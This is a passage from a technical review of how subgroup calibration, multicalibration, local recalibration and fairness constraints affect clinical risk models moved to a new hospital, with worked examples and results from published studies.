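Subgroup calibration acts on the mix error. If w has one value in each group, the mix error is the average of the model's errors in the groups at home, weighted by the groups' shares at the new hospital. A model that is right in each group has no mix error, whatever the new shares are. More generally, let h(X) be a weighted combination of the groups on the developer's list. Then

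mix error = E_home[h(X) · (Y − f)] + E_home[(w(X) − h(X)) · (Y − f)].

Multicalibration keeps the part with h small. The remainder is no larger than the average distance between w and h, so the protection depends on how well the listed groups describe the difference between the two hospitals. Groups chosen for fairness may describe it badly. If the new hospital differs mainly in how ill its patients are, calibrating the model separately for men and women will do little to reduce its average error there.

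The same reasoning shows when subgroup calibration carries over to a new hospital. The mix error for women is E_home[w(X) · (Y − f)], taken over women only. It can be large even if the model is calibrated for women as a whole at home, because the new hospital may see older or sicker women. Ye and Li proved that calibration carries over for a group if the developer calibrated the model at home for that group under every plausible reweighting of patients. The developer would need to check calibration for older women, sicker women and so on, as well as for women as a whole.

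### A model that gains and then loses

The two groups from the earlier example show both parts of the error. Suppose the mix is reversed at the new hospital, with 80% of patients in group 2. The pooled model gives everyone 12%, while the subgroup-calibrated model gives 10% to group 1 and 20% to group 2.

| | Home hospital | New hospital, same risks | New hospital, lower risk in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
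| Patients in group 2 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Risk in group 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Risk in group 2 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| True average risk | 12% | 18% | 11.6% |
| Average prediction, pooled model | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Average prediction, subgroup-calibrated model | 12% | 18% | 18% |

When only the mix changes, the pooled model's predictions are six points too low on average, while the subgroup-calibrated model's are exactly right. The pooled model's error is all mix error. Its predictions are two points too high for group 1 and eight too low for group 2, so the average shortfall is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 8 = 6 points.

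When group 2's risk also falls to 12%, the fall changes the average risk by 0.8 × (12 − 20) = −6.4 points, so the subgroup-calibrated model's predictions are 6.4 points too high on average. The pooled model's predictions are only 0.4 points too high, because its error from the change in group mix cancels most of the error from the fall in risk. The pooled model has the smaller average error whenever group 2's risk at the new hospital is below 16.25%.

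That cancellation is due to chance. If group 2's risk had risen to 28% instead, the subgroup-calibrated model's prediction would be 6.4 points too low and the pooled model's 12.4 points. So if risks are as likely to rise as to fall, subgroup calibration is the better choice. But some gaps between groups can be expected to shrink. A gap at the original hospital may partly reflect local referral or coding, and calibrating to it carries it over to the new hospital. The gap may also be partly noise, since with 40 outcomes among 200 patients, the 95% interval for group 2's risk runs from about 14.5% to 25.5%.

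A model can rank patients better than another and still be less well calibrated. At the new hospital where group 2's risk is 12%, the subgroup-calibrated model still correctly ranks group 2 above group 1, so its AUROC is 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the pooled model. The derivation applies only to average error, not to AUROC.

### Universal adaptability

Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), turned the argument about mix error into a theorem. They compared their method with propensity weighting, which estimates how likely a person with given features is to come from the new population, then reweights the home outcomes to match, and so needs new weights for each new population. They proved that one model, corrected at home over a family of possible weights, can estimate the average outcome in any new population almost as well. The extra error is at most the tolerance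 α plus the distance between the true weights and the weights in the family.

The theorem assumes that people with the same features have the same risk in both populations, so the risk change is zero. It also covers only the average outcome and needs only multiaccuracy. A model could therefore predict the right number of deaths at a hospital even if patients with a score of 30% die 10% of the time.

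They tested the method on two American household surveys linked to death records. The home data came from 20,050 adults in a survey with much higher proportions of Black, Hispanic and elderly people than the general population, and the target was a survey of 19,738 people. They fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, using features such as age, sex, ethnicity, income and smoking to predict death within 15 years. They then corrected the forest using only home data. The table shows errors in estimated mortality for some of the groups, in percentage points.

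| Group in the target survey | Observed mortality | Random forest | Corrected random forest | Propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | +1.1 | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Women | 16.5% | +2.4 | +0.9 | +2.4 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | +6.0 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Aged 75 or over | 86.3% | +0.5 | +2.2 | +3.5 |
| Black | 18.9% | −0.7 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | +2.9 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

The correction reduced the error in 11 of the 12 groups examined, and increased it only for people aged 75 or over. The conditions were favourable because both surveys covered the same country, used the same death index, and differed mainly in whom they sampled, which is close to a pure change of mix. Hospitals also differ in how they treat patients and record outcomes, so the surveys provide little evidence about the risk change between hospitals.

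In a further test, Kim and colleagues used opinion survey data to predict whether people had voted, and exaggerated the shift between an online sample and a reference sample. Correction with a linear auditor kept errors low. Correction with decision trees worked when a tree-shaped rule had generated the shift, but left considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic formula.

In Ye and Li's simulations, by contrast, the shifts were nonlinear and tree auditors reduced errors much more than linear ones did. Ye and Li suggest trees as a safer default when the developer knows little about the likely shift, but Kim and colleagues found that trees can fail too. In both studies the correction worked when the auditor could represent the actual shift, which a developer usually cannot check before seeing the new hospital's patients.

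Leaving group membership out of the data causes a similar failure. When Ye and Li removed the group variables from both the model and the auditor, the correction barely improved the groups' calibration. A hospital that doesn't record ethnicity therefore can't use this method to prepare for a change in ethnic mix, except through other features related to ethnicity.

### Calibration at every training hospital

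A developer with data from several hospitals can treat the hospital as the group and require calibration at each one. Wald, Feder and colleagues argue in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) that this helps expose shortcuts. If patients with a score of 90% have a true risk of 85% at one hospital and 95% at another, the features behind that score evidently relate to risk differently at the two. The model may therefore be relying on a relationship that won't hold at a third.

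Their example is lung cancer. Smoking causes the disease, the disease causes signs on an X-ray, and both relationships are the same everywhere. Marks that technicians put on X-rays may also be associated with cancer, but the strength of that association varies by hospital. A model that uses the marks will be overconfident where the association is weak and underconfident where it is strong, so it has to ignore them to be calibrated everywhere.

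Wald and colleagues proved this for linear models with normally distributed features. If d features are unreliable, a linear classifier that is calibrated at more than 2d sufficiently different hospitals must give all of them zero weight, and it will then be calibrated at new hospitals too. With ten unreliable features, the theorem requires at least 21 hospitals. With fewer, the effects of several unreliable features might cancel out at every training hospital but not at a new one. A second theorem, for continuous outcomes, also covers features that cause the outcome and whose distribution varies between hospitals.

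The theorems assume unlimited data, no hidden variables and no direct effect of the hospital on the outcome. Differences between hospitals in treatment or coding would violate the last assumption. The classification theorem also assumes that the disease is equally common everywhere. If prevalence differs, the calibration requirement can rule out a good model, because a change in prevalence breaks calibration even for a diagnostic model that uses only stable signs of disease. Wald and colleagues describe their theory as motivation for the method, not a full justification.

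They tested the idea on tumour detection in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images from several hospitals. They started from three kinds of neural network: one with ordinary training, one trained to align image features across hospitals (DeepCORAL), and one trained to find features with the same relation to the outcome at every hospital (invariant risk minimisation, or IRM). They recalibrated each network's scores in two ways, once on data pooled across hospitals and once to minimise the error at the worst hospital. Their main method, CLOvE, instead retrained the top layers with a penalty on calibration error at each hospital. The table gives accuracy at a hospital that supplied no training data, with the standard deviation across four runs in brackets.

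| Training method | No calibration | Pooled recalibration | Worst-hospital recalibration | CLOvE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7% (14.4) | 71.2% (8.9) | 71.2% (8.6) | 75.8% (4.9) |
| DeepCORAL | 72.4% (4.4) | 76.0% (5.4) | 76.8% (6.5) | 80.0% (3.9) |
| IRM | 70.9% (6.8) | 73.3% (6.6) | 73.4% (6.9) | 74.0% (6.1) |

The CLOvE penalty raised accuracy in all three cases. With ordinary training the gain was nine points, but the runs varied so much that this is only slightly more than one standard error, assuming the runs are independent. The gain of 7.5 points with DeepCORAL is better supported.

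Recalibrating for the worst hospital did hardly any better than recalibrating on the pooled data, so at least part of the improvement didn't depend on calibration at each hospital. Recalibration also can't reverse the order of two images' scores, so it raised accuracy by changing which images scored above the cut-off, and a ranking measure such as AUROC would have shown little or no gain. The experiment did not compare patient groups, so it is evidence about accuracy at a new hospital, not fairness.

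### When the risks themselves change

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, extended the theory to cases where patients with the same features have different risks. They let the groups depend on the outcome as well as the features. Define w(X, Y) as the frequency of patients with features X and outcome Y at the new hospital, divided by their frequency at home. Then

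E_new[Y − f] = E_home[w(X, Y) · (Y − f(X))],

with no separate term for the risk change. The difficulty has moved into w, which now depends on outcomes at the new hospital. The developer can estimate such weights only from hospitals that have already supplied outcomes, so a new hospital benefits only if it resembles some blend of them.

If a model is multicalibrated for these weights, relabelling its scores at any of the hospitals they cover would barely reduce its squared error. This guarantees good calibration, but the model may still rank patients poorly. In the two-group example, group 2's risk is 20% at home and 12% at the new hospital, so no model that gives group 2 its own score can be calibrated at both. A model that gives everyone 12% is calibrated at home and off by only 0.4 percentage points at the new hospital, but it can't distinguish between patients. Wu and colleagues show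 that this trade-off between accuracy and stability is general. The true risk always satisfies multicalibration with ordinary groups, but when groups depend on the outcome, there may be no useful model that does.

They also proved a stronger result for covariate shift, where risks given the features stay the same. If the groups are rich enough, a multicalibrated model is nearly as accurate at the new hospital as the best possible model. But the calibration requirement is far too strict to achieve. For a model with ten distinct scores, guaranteeing a squared error within 0.03 of the best possible requires a squared calibration error below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

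The practical algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, rounds a trained model's scores into levels. Within each level, it estimates the outcome from weights that reflect which training population a case probably came from. It then retrains the model to predict those estimates, and repeats until the error stops improving. None of the tests used hospital data.

In a test on predicting personal income across occupations, MC-Pseudolabel had an error of 0.428, against 0.487 for ordinary training and 0.455 for CLOvE. A model trained on data from the target population reached 0.332, so MC-Pseudolabel closed a little over a third of the gap between ordinary training and that model. In a test on predicting poverty from satellite images of new countries, the correlation with true wealth was 0.50 for MC-Pseudolabel, 0.48 for ordinary training and 0.46 for CLOvE, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.09. CLOvE reached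 0.51 when the researchers tuned it on data from outside the training countries. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the strength of CLOvE's penalty. The best value depends on the shift, which makes it hard to choose for a developer who has no data from the new hospital.

More recent theory has tightened the guarantee without removing the need for outcomes from the new hospital. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, studied models that give yes-or-no answers. Older results bound a model's error rate at the new hospital by the sum of three quantities:

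- the lowest error rate that any rule in a chosen class achieves at home;
- λ, which here means the lowest total error that a single rule makes at the two hospitals together;
- a measure of how differently the patients' features are distributed.

Stavropoulos proved that the upper bound on a multiaccurate model's error at the new hospital doesn't need to include the lowest home error rate. If the two hospitals are identical and the best rule is wrong for 10% of patients, the bound falls from 30% to 20%, which is still twice the best rule's error rate.

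Stavropoulos also defines a measure called shift multiaccuracy, which a developer can compute from home outcomes and the new hospital's patient features. The developer can therefore adapt a model before the new hospital has recorded any outcomes. But the bound still includes λ, and estimating λ generally requires outcomes from the new hospital.

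## Subgroup calibration tested on patient data

Several teams have corrected subgroup calibration in clinical models and reported large improvements. Most of them tested the corrected model on new patients from the same hospital or insurer that supplied the data for the correction. This can detect overfitting, but it can't show whether the improvement would hold at a new hospital.

### A COVID-19 model built before there were patients

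In early 2020 Clalit Health Services, which insures over half of Israel's population, wanted to know which of its members were most likely to die if they caught COVID-19, but it had no records of patients with the disease. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) therefore started with a baseline model for a related outcome, hospitalization with a severe respiratory infection or sepsis within a year. The model used 24 features and had an AUROC of 0.82 on 315,000 members held out of training.

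They then took the death rates by age and by sex that China's disease control agency had published for COVID-19 patients there and adjusted them for Israel's mix of ages and sexes. Finally, they corrected the baseline scores until the average in each group was within one percentage point of its target. This controls only group averages, so it is closer to multiaccuracy than to multicalibration. They had also planned to correct for chronic diseases, but doubted the quality of the Chinese data on these.

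Clalit began using the scores in mid-March 2020, just before the first COVID-19 death in Israel. The scores were later tested on 4,179 members diagnosed by 16 April, 143 of whom died, and had an AUROC of 0.943. A cut-off of 5% flagged 15% of the patients, including 88% of those who died, while the US CDC's list of risk factors flagged 40% of the patients, including 98% of those who died.

The disease and outcome were new, but the insurer was the same. The death rates came from another country, so the study gives some evidence that group-level risks from one country can apply in another. It gives weaker evidence for the correction itself, because the researchers compared the corrected model only with the uncorrected one. The baseline predicted a different event and its scores were too low for COVID-19 deaths, so raising every score by the same factor might have helped too. Age also explains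 much of the high AUROC, since the patients who died were 80 years old on average and the survivors 43.

The most important limitation, according to Barda and colleagues, was that nobody could test the model before doctors started using it. Clinicians at Clalit reviewed the predictions by hand as a partial substitute.

### Two imported risk scores in Israel

A second study with several of the same researchers, *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021), tested the method on two established scores. It applied the Pooled Cohort Equations, an American formula for cardiovascular risk, to 1,021,041 Israeli patients, and FRAX, which estimates fracture risk, to 1,116,324. It defined subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

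Both scores were well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in many subgroups. The researchers measured subgroup calibration by calibration-in-the-large, which compares a group's average prediction with its observed event rate. The correction reduced the standard deviation of this measure across subgroups to about a ninth of its original size for the cardiovascular score and a quarter for FRAX (variance reductions of 98.8% and 94.3%). The AUROC hardly changed.

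The researchers made the correction using 70% of the patients and tested it on the other 30%. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026) points out that the researchers had no dataset from outside Clalit, so the test doesn't show that a corrected score stays calibrated elsewhere. Every subgroup also had at least 5,000 patients, which few single hospitals could match.

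The study does test the original scores in a population new to them, Israel. They were well calibrated on average there but had large errors in subgroups, and correcting them with local data removed most of those errors.

### Two Boston emergency departments

Lett and colleagues used datasets of a size more typical of a single hospital, with 160,016 visits to the adult emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. They predicted which patients the hospital would admit. At each site they randomly split the visits in half, developed a model on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 100 times.

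They compared two ways of choosing the groups for multicalibration. Marginal correction treats ethnicity and gender separately, so Black patients are one group and women are another. Intersectional correction also treats Black women as a group. The table shows the average calibration error across the intersecting groups. An error of 0.08 means that predictions typically differ from the observed rates by eight percentage points.

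| | Adult department | Children's department |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Marginal correction | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Intersectional correction | 0.065 | 0.080 |

The gains came with almost no loss of AUROC, but they were partial. The algorithm's target was an error of at most 0.01 in every cell, but the average error on unseen patients from the same hospital was still at least six times that. Some groups were tiny. For example, American Indian or Alaska Native men made up only 0.1% of adult visits.

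No model was transferred between the hospitals. One department treats adults and the other treats children, and the children's model also used laboratory orders and medication from the first hour of the visit, so the models could not have been swapped directly.

### A test with shifted populations

*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on transfer. The researchers trained models on real patient data, corrected the average prediction in subgroups that combined features such as age, gender and socioeconomic status, and tested the models on populations that differed from the one used for development. One experiment simulated a change of place and time, and the other simulated a change caused by migration.

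After the shift, the correction still reduced the mean error in calibration-in-the-large in the target populations by 71.8% and the variance of that error by 70.7%, averaged over the two experiments. This supports the theory that subgroup correction protects against changes in the mix of patients. But the experiments simulated the shifts, so they may miss differences in coding or measurement between real hospitals. The result also covers only group averages.

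### Does the extra step beat ordinary calibration?

A developer could also train a good model and calibrate it for all patients together. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, compared these options on nine datasets, five of them tabular, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. On the tabular datasets, they ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models.

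They measured each model by the calibration error in its worst group. The table shows the results for MEPS, an American survey of medical care; their version has about 10,000 records. Isotonic regression is an ordinary calibration method that ignores groups. It replaces scores with observed event rates, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower risk.

| Type of model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm | Newer multicalibration algorithm |
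|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

Multicalibration helped the last three models, which were badly calibrated, but did not significantly improve the first three, which were already fairly well calibrated. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression gave most of the same benefit.

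The original algorithm has the same error (0.104) and accuracy (83.5%) for all six models, probably because its best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none for the underlying model. The correction needs patients the model was not trained on, so setting patients aside for it leaves fewer for training. On a dataset of mortgage applications, a neural network had the best worst-group calibration when 40% of the data went to the correction, and the best accuracy when 10% did. Accuracy differed by about two points between the two settings.

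Multicalibration did better on large image and language datasets. For one network that detects tumours in microscope images, it reduced the worst-group error from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), useful corrections are hard to design partly because predictions must be rounded to a limited set of values at every step.

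These results suggest that some of the improvement in the Boston study might have come from ordinary recalibration, because Lett and colleagues compared multicalibration against no correction.

The results from Hansen and colleagues also seem to conflict with the Israeli results, where scores with good overall calibration were poorly calibrated in many subgroups. A plausible reason is that Hansen and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of data, whereas the Israeli study used scores developed elsewhere. A model can learn the differences between groups in its training population without any special step, but those differences may not be the same in another population. If so, good calibration in the training population is least informative about subgroups when the model is used at a new hospital.

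### Calibration lost on the way

Recent external validations have found large calibration errors. *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* tested a model that predicts which older people will need hospital care for a fall or fracture. In general practices in Bradford, England, the model ranked patients well (AUROC 0.816) but overestimated risk at every level. Its calibration-in-the-large was −0.874 on the log-odds scale, so the actual odds were about 42% of the predicted odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of roughly 9%.

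The error can also be concentrated in one group. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* tested the Stanford opioid model at the Veterans Health Administration, where 34.3% of surgical patients had prolonged use, compared with 14.7% at Stanford. AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. Calibration was worst for patients with depression and for those who had taken opioids before surgery, and for the latter group the model underestimated risks below 60%. Developers who chose groups by ethnicity, sex and age would not have corrected for earlier opioid use.

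Poor calibration at a new hospital can have causes other than the move. In a study of deaths after surgery, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 99,735 operations in Seoul and another on 74,255 at a hospital in Sichuan, then tested each on the other's data. AUROC remained high, at 0.878 for the Korean model in China and 0.908 for the Chinese model in Korea, but the calibration slopes were only 0.28 and 0.49. The researchers recommended recalibration at each site.

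But the calibration slopes were already 0.35 and 0.40 in the original setting. According to the reported calibration line, fewer than 2% of Korean patients to whom the Korean model gave a 50% risk of death would be expected to die. Only one operation in 200 ended in death, and the researchers had given deaths extra weight in training to compensate, which inflates predicted risks. Much of the miscalibration therefore probably came from the training method, and the developers could have corrected it before trying the model elsewhere.

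### Updating the model with local data

A new hospital that has recorded enough outcomes can correct the scores itself. The standard method works with the logit of a risk, which is the logarithm of its odds:

logit(new risk) = a + b · logit(old risk).

An intercept update estimates the intercept a and keeps the slope b at 1. This multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as in the correction for prevalence shift described earlier. An intercept and slope update estimates both a and b, so it can also make overly extreme predictions more moderate. A per-group update estimates a and b separately for each group.

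Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated 2,592 combinations of shift and sample size. Updating only the intercept did poorly when the features had a different relationship with the outcome in the new population. Updating the slope as well often beat building a new model from local data alone, but the resulting calibration was less stable from sample to sample. At a large health system in New York, however, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that updating both the intercept and slope generally worked better than updating the intercept alone, for patients overall and across subgroups.

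The number of patients needed depends on the precision that the hospital wants. To estimate the average risk to within a proportion δ of its true value, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² · (1 − p) / (p · δ²)

patients, where p is the outcome rate. If 10% of patients have the outcome and the hospital accepts an error of a fifth either way, that is about 860 patients. The table extends the example to the other updates, assuming that the slope should be right to within 0.2 and that the logits of the scores have a standard deviation of 1.

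| Update | Numbers to estimate | Approximate number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | One | 860 |
| Intercept and slope | Two | 1,500 |
| Intercept per group | One for each group | 860 in each group |
| Intercept and slope per group | Two for each group | 1,500 in each group |

Halving the margins of error quadruples all these sample sizes. The per-group sizes are the hardest to reach. If a group makes up 5% of patients, the hospital must record outcomes for about 17,000 patients to include 860 from that group.

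Formal guidelines can require much more, even when calibration is not tested by subgroup. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, applied one such guideline to a model that predicts unplanned readmission at three hospitals in Tennessee.

| Hospital | Patients required | Patients available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 14,224 | 42,303 |
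| First satellite hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second satellite hospital | 15,299 | 905 |

A correction fitted at the urban centre left the scores worse calibrated at the satellites than at the centre. Pooling data from all three hospitals barely changed this, because 88% to 97% of the pooled patients came from the centre. When the satellites used only their own patients, calibration moved closer to the ideal but varied more from year to year. Resampling those patients to reach the required number worked at the first satellite but not at the second, probably because the correction overfitted the second satellite's few patients.

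Brown and colleagues also ran a simulation with American intensive care records in which they added artificial patients generated by a model of the real ones. Deep learning methods improved calibration most. Artificial patients can stabilize an estimate, but a generator trained on 905 patients has little data on groups that hardly appear among them.

Even with enough data, updating a model with one intercept and slope for all patients leaves AUROC unchanged and may leave calibration poor. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* found that models for resource-limited settings could still be badly calibrated after updating, and suggests that the features were related to death differently in the populations used to develop, update and test the models.

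### Whether calibration at home still matters

Some local updates can make much of the developer's work on subgroups irrelevant. In the earlier two-group example, the pooled model predicts a 12% risk for everyone, and the subgroup-calibrated model predicts 10% for group 1 and 20% for group 2. At the new hospital, 80% of patients are in group 2. The table shows the predictions after the hospital updates one intercept for all patients, with the true risks in brackets.

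| New hospital | Model from home | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risks as at home | Pooled | 18% (10%) | 18% (20%) |
| Same risks as at home | Subgroup-calibrated | 10% (10%) | 20% (20%) |
| Lower risk in group 2 | Pooled | 11.6% (10%) | 11.6% (12%) |
| Lower risk in group 2 | Subgroup-calibrated | 6.2% (10%) | 12.9% (12%) |

Updating the intercept gives all four versions the right average risk for the hospital as a whole, but a single intercept can't correct errors that differ between groups. If both groups' risks are the same as at the original hospital, the subgroup-calibrated model is exactly right, and the pooled model overestimates group 1's risk by eight percentage points. If group 2's risk is lower than at the original hospital, the subgroup-calibrated model predicts too many events overall before the update. The update then lowers the predicted odds for everyone, including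 group 1, whose risk is unchanged, and the pooled model is more accurate in both groups.

If the hospital updates the intercept separately in each group, all four versions give the right average in both groups, regardless of their subgroup calibration at home. Under the assumptions above, this requires about 860 patients in each group, so home calibration matters most for groups too small to update locally. A hospital could also combine the home and local estimates by moving each group's intercept only part of the way towards the local one, and further for larger groups.

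Per-group updates can change which patients rank highest, because they raise one group's scores relative to another's. They also make group membership part of the model. A separate intercept for each ethnic group is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race, which many clinicians oppose unless there is a strong causal reason to include it.

### The case against recalibrating by reflex

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to recalibrating a model without asking why it is miscalibrated. They imagine a model developed at hospital A that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The miscalibration arises because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently.

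Whether the recalibrated model is better depends on facts that aren't in the calibration data. If hospital B's pathology method is unusual, the original model is better for most other hospitals. If both methods are common, each hospital should choose the version that matches its own method. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's method, the original model will soon be better there too, and the recalibrated one will give patients wrong risk estimates.

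The same concern applies to fairness, because a model recalibrated to records that under-count a disease in one group will repeat the error. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, a paper on prediction models in cancer care, supports calibration to local outcomes but warns that it can embed inequalities in care. Recalibrating separately for each group carries the greatest risk of this, because it reproduces each group's recorded rate most closely.

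Swaminathan and colleagues also question how local model updates should be. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so validating a sepsis model separately at each one is unrealistic. Unlike a local correction, an explanation of a model's error can help other hospitals. One prostate cancer model, for example, underestimated risk partly because research studies had recorded every family history of the disease, while clinics tended to note only the serious ones. A hospital that knows this can choose a model developed on clinical records without collecting new data.

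The main reply is that the cause of miscalibration is often unknown, and patients receive inaccurate risk estimates in the meantime. Elayan and colleagues cite an American intensive care score that overestimated deaths in Japan more than twofold until researchers recalibrated it with Japanese data. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (2021), Mishra, McClelland and colleagues accept that investigators can sometimes find and fix the cause, but consider recalibration appropriate in other cases. One of their methods gives priority to patients near the cut-off for treatment, where an error is most likely to change a decision.

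The two sides disagree less than the title *Against reflexive recalibration* suggests. Swaminathan and colleagues agree that recalibration would help in many versions of their cancer example, and that even a partial understanding of the cause is useful. Some causes are also easy to check. A hospital can check whether it defines the outcome as the developer did, whether its laboratory measures the features in the same way, and whether the model was calibrated where it was developed. For the surgical model from Seoul, the last check would have exposed the problem without any data from Sichuan.

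## Parity constraints during training and how they can help or harm at a new hospital

Subgroup calibration allows scores to differ between groups as much as the recorded outcomes do. Demographic parity and equalised odds restrict those differences, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate at the home hospital. The loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if the differences come from local circumstances that don't hold at the new hospital.

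### Penalties, adversaries and worst-group training

Pfohl and colleagues trained neural networks with the penalty method described earlier, in which λ sets the weight of the penalty. For demographic parity, their penalty compares each group's score distribution with that of all patients. For equalised odds, it makes this comparison separately among patients with and without the outcome, and for equal opportunity, only among patients with the outcome.

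The simplest comparison is the difference between the groups' average scores, which can be zero even if one group's scores are far more spread out. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is stricter. It compares the groups' averages for a broad family of smooth functions of the score and takes the largest difference, so it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

A second method trains two models side by side. In the version that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) proposed in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, a predictor estimates the outcome, and an adversary estimates the person's group from the predictor's score. The adversary's training minimises its own error, L_A, while the predictor's training minimises

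L_P − α · L_A,

where L_P is the predictor's error and α sets the strength of the constraint. The predictor therefore does better when its scores reveal little about the group. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the scores have to hide only what the outcome doesn't already reveal.

Other versions connect the adversary to the network's internal representation, the numbers the network computes between the input and the score. If the representation contains no information about the group, the score can't contain any either. But Han and Baldwin (2021) note in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, a paper on language models, that in practice this training is often unstable and leaves much of the group information in place.

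A parity constraint can also reverse a model's dependence on the group instead of removing it. Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome that was more common in one group, then trained models on group membership and a measurement that was also higher in that group. Ordinary logistic regression put a weight of 0.7 on each. After adversarial training for demographic parity, the weights were about 0.6 on the measurement and −0.6 on the group. Deleting the group variable would not have achieved parity, because the measurement was correlated with the group.

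The third method, group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), doesn't ask for equality. It minimises the average error in whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average error in group g).

Training a model to minimize error in its worst group gives some protection at a new hospital. If patients within each group are alike at both hospitals, the average error at the new hospital can't exceed the error in the worst group, whatever the mix of groups. Resampling is a simpler, related method in which the developer trains on equal numbers from each group or gives small groups more weight.

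GroupDRO can fail when a network is large enough to memorise its training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, grouped by hair colour and gender. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Under standard settings, both ordinary training and GroupDRO fitted almost every training image in every group, so GroupDRO had almost no training error left to reduce. Accuracy on new images in the worst group was 41% for both methods. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 87% for GroupDRO and 38% for ordinary training.

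### When group membership is a shortcut

Group membership can be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the outcome in the home data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Suppose a disease affects 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 at the home hospital because of how local doctors refer patients, and the two groups are the same size. A finding on a scan appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of patients without it, in both groups. The finding therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it multiplies the odds of disease by 4.

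For patients with the finding, a model that uses the group estimates a risk of 63% in group 1 (odds of 0.43 × 4 = 1.71) and 31% in group 2 (odds of 0.11 × 4 = 0.44). A group-blind model starts from the overall prevalence of 20% and estimates 50% for both groups. The table shows each model's error in estimating the true risk for these patients, in percentage points, and the share of all patients it classifies correctly at a cut-off of 40%.

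| Prevalence at the new hospital (group 1, group 2) | Error, model using group | Error, group-blind model | Correct, model using group | Correct, group-blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 10% (unchanged) | 0 and 0 | 13 and 19 | 85% | 80% |
| 25%, 15% (gap halved) | 6 and 11 | 7 and 9 | 82.5% | 80% |
| 20%, 20% (no gap) | 13 and 19 | 0 and 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10%, 30% (reversed) | 32 and 32 | 19 and 13 | 75% | 80% |

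The group-blind model's risk estimates are worse than those of the model that uses the group if the gap between the groups stays the same, about as good once half the gap has disappeared, and clearly better if the gap reverses. The model that uses the group remains more accurate through larger changes in the gap, but it never flags anyone in group 2, so it misses every case there. The group-blind model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups at all four hospitals, which satisfies equalised odds.

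Demographic parity requires the two groups to have the same average score. The finding is more common in group 1, so the group-blind model's average score is 23% in group 1 and 17% in group 2. A developer could equalise the averages by adding about five points to every score in group 2. At the hospital with the reversed prevalences, the averages would then be 17% in group 1 and 28% in group 2, twice the gap without the adjustment.

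Ignoring the group protects only against a change in the difference between groups. If the disease becomes half as common in both groups, the true risks for patients with the finding fall to 41% and 17%, but the group-blind model still predicts 50%.

In this example, a developer can build the group-blind model by leaving out one variable. That doesn't work for an X-ray because a network can infer the patient's sex from the image, so the developer needs a penalty or an adversary.

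### Matching the constraint to the causes

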